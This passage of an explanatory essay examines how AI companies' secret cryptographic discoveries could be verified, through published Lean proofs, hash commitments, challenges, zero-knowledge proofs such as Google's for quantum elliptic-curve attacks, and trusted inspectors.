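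"Valid" is a judgement about the mathematics, so the British statement goes further than the American one. But Martin does not report whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves. If they relied on an American assessment, the two governments' statements together are little stronger as evidence than one. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts outside government, who had only the public warnings, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The two companies did not say in their statement whether they found the same weaknesses, which would be good evidence because they are rivals.

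### The lattice papers

Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a different set of cryptographic results in full, with proofs in Lean. They concern lattice cryptography, which hides a secret in a very high-dimensional grid of points. The main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice systems, including the type used in two of the new American standards.

Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, concludes that the attack is far too slow to threaten the standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall far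 short of breaking their smallest versions. The attack's advantage appears as a size parameter, n, grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and increase their security in another way.

Nobody could ever run this attack, so it can't be demonstrated, but outsiders can check it because the proofs are public and a computer can verify them. The panel's statement doesn't include the calculation behind its estimate of the resources the attack would need, but outsiders can make their own estimate from the published papers.

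Anthropic also said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. The proofs can't confirm this, because it depends on how hard the company looked. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

### Commitments

A developer that can't publish a result yet can still arrange to prove later that it already had the result. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs. An anagram doesn't fully commit its author to one claim, though, because the same letters can spell something else. When Galileo circulated one about Saturn in 1610, Johannes Kepler read it as an announcement that Mars has two moons.

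A modern commitment uses a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer publishes the hash now and the file later, so anyone can check that the two match. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash, so the developer can't substitute a different text. If the text is short, such as the name of one algorithm, an outsider could uncover it by hashing every likely name. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

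A commitment shows that the developer had a particular text by a certain date, but the text may be wrong, since a false proof can be hashed just as a valid one can. A developer could also publish the hashes of ten incompatible predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so outsiders need to know how many hashes it published. The joint statement of 5 December doesn't include a hash, so if Anthropic and OpenAI publish their methods in a few years, the statement won't help anyone confirm that they had those methods in 2026.

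### Challenges

A developer can also prove that it has a secret method by doing something that would be practically impossible without it. Suppose a developer claims to have a fast way to factor large numbers. A sceptic picks two large primes at random, multiplies them and sends the developer only the product. If the developer returns the primes, the sceptic can check them with one multiplication. The sceptic has to choose the primes because the developer could otherwise multiply two primes it already knew.

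The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses a similar check in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post about cryptographic attacks that Anthropic announced by July. One was a complete attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that took a few hours against a weakened version. Green calls such attacks extremely easy to verify, because anyone who has the code can see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. If the code were secret, a sceptic could send the company a message and ask for a forged signature.

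An attack can be verified from its output only if somebody can finish running it. A discovery that cuts the time needed to break a cipher from a trillion years to a billion may be important mathematics, but the attack would still take too long to demonstrate. Green says that a subtler speedup, such as Anthropic's result on the widely used cipher AES, is much harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to read the formal statement.

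A public challenge also reveals where the weakness is. If a company starts factoring numbers that other people chose, everyone will know to look for a faster way to factor. A government could set the challenge in private, but the public would then have to trust its report of the outcome.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a company says it has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. This can be very hard for a large map, and the company doesn't want to show its solution. It can do the following instead:

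1. The company swaps the colours at random, for example by making every red country blue and every blue country red, and covers each country with a card.
2. The checker points to any border.
3. The company lifts the cards on the two sides of that border, and the checker confirms that the colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

If the company doesn't have a valid colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, a checker who picks at random has at least a 1% chance of finding such a border in each round. The chance that the company passes all 1,400 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, which is less than one in a million. The checker learns nothing about the colouring, because each round shows only two different colours chosen at random, and the checker could have produced such a pair by rolling a die. Online, the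 company uses commitments instead of cards.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure commitments exist, every claim with a certificate that a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof. This includes theorems with Lean proofs. In principle, a company could prove that it has a file that Lean's kernel accepts as a proof of a published statement, without revealing the file.

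#### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about how large a quantum computer would have to be to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimates that 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would be enough. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates are operations whose number largely determines how long the attack takes. One of the best earlier designs needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and more than twice as many logical qubits.

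The researchers withheld their circuits, the detailed instructions for the quantum computer, because attackers might use them. But they also worried that an alarming estimate without evidence could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other teams to follow their example by proving such results without publishing the circuits.

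Most of the attack consists of repeating one operation, the addition of two points on a curve, 28 times. An ordinary computer can simulate Google's circuit for this operation, so the researchers wrote a public program that takes the secret circuit and carries out four steps:

- it computes the circuit's hash, which Google published;
- it generates 9,024 test inputs from the contents of the circuit;
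- it checks that the circuit gives the right answer for all of them;
- it checks that the numbers of qubits and gates stay below stated limits.

The zero-knowledge proof shows that the program ran to the end on a circuit with the published hash. Google could not choose easy inputs, because the inputs depend on the circuit. If a circuit were wrong for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10³⁹. The chance has to be this small because a cheat could privately try billions of minor changes to a bad circuit until one version passed, so one in a million would be no protection. The attack still works if the circuit is wrong for a few inputs, so the researchers didn't need to prove that it is always right.

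The proof covers only part of what the paper claims. Anyone can work out the total number of gates from the number needed for one addition. The total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million, where 196,608 is the number of gates needed to look up values in a table. But the paper's estimate that a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built, and the proof can't confirm those assumptions.

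#### A forged proof and an open rediscovery

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* called this kind of proof arguably stronger than peer review for such claims. Google's proof had a flaw, however, that an ordinary referee might also have missed. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes errors in Google's program that made it possible to hide a circuit's resource use. The security company used them to forge a proof that a circuit needed no Toffoli gates, and Google's original checking code accepted it. The cryptography worked, but the program whose output it certified was faulty. Google has since fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says that the scientific claims are unaffected. It concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who write it rather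 than in scientific experts.

About two months after Google's paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) provided better evidence for Google's claim. It presented circuits with very similar resource requirements, along with code that anyone can test.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
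| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, who discovered the original improvement at Google, was not surprised. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team's earlier papers already contained the key ideas. Gidney also gives three general reasons why such secrets don't last or aren't worth keeping: announcing a secret draws people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and the announcement tells criminals whom to threaten. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly," which is the opposite of what Babbush and Neven had recommended.

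### What a zero-knowledge proof can't cover

A zero-knowledge proof hides the reasons for a statement but not the statement. To prove the December discoveries this way, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to state publicly what they had proved, and the name of the weak algorithm may be what they want to hide. They could prove a vaguer statement, for example that at least one of ten listed algorithms is weaker than people believe, but that would still narrow the search for anyone looking for the weakness.

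The method suits claims that a computer can check from a file, such as a formal theorem or the result of a calculation. It can also support some claims about a model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that a given response came from it. A customer could use this to check that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, although the response might still be false.

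Claims about biology and chemistry are much harder to prove in secret. Suppose an AI system predicts that a pathogen has some dangerous property, or designs a way to make a toxic substance. The developer has a good reason to withhold the details, but whether the claim is true depends on how organisms or chemicals behave. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret set of measurements has a certain average, but not that anyone made the measurements. A challenge would be worse, since the developer would have to produce the thing people are worried about.

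### Trusted inspectors

When a claim's outputs are kept secret, the public has to rely on inspectors who examine the result in confidence and report their conclusions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did something like this in December, though it is unclear how much it inspected.

The main objection to using inspectors is that the public has to trust them instead of checking the claim directly. Anyone can check a published Lean proof by running the kernel, but when the output is secret, outsiders can only ask whether the inspector is competent and honest. Inspectors may also have interests of their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes.

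The NSA's record shows why official assurances are hard to interpret. In the 1970s IBM consulted the NSA while designing an encryption standard called DES, and critics suspected that its unexplained tables of numbers hid a weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new type of attack and found that the tables gave unusually good protection against it. IBM's designers had known about the attack since 1974 and kept it secret. Later the NSA promoted a random-number generator whose output would be predictable to anyone who had chosen its constants in a certain way, and the American standards agency withdrew it in 2014. Outsiders who had only the NSA's word could not have told which of the two designs to trust.

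Defenders of inspection can reply that most people also accept the results of public checks on authority, including those of the Riemann proof. But these people are protected because anyone could repeat a public check and expose a false report. Inspection can recover some of this protection if several inspectors with different interests see the result, and if the developer publishes its hash now and the full text once the danger has passed. Everyone could then check the result and see whether the inspectors were right. The joint statement gives no date for publishing the December discoveries.

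In the meantime, organisations may not need to settle whether the claim is true. CIRG was already recommending the move to the new standards because a future quantum computer could break the old systems. Martin reports that the British agency has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, and Whitehouse said that such deadlines "aren't optional". A company that follows this advice will be protected against the December weaknesses if they are real, and will lose little if they are not.
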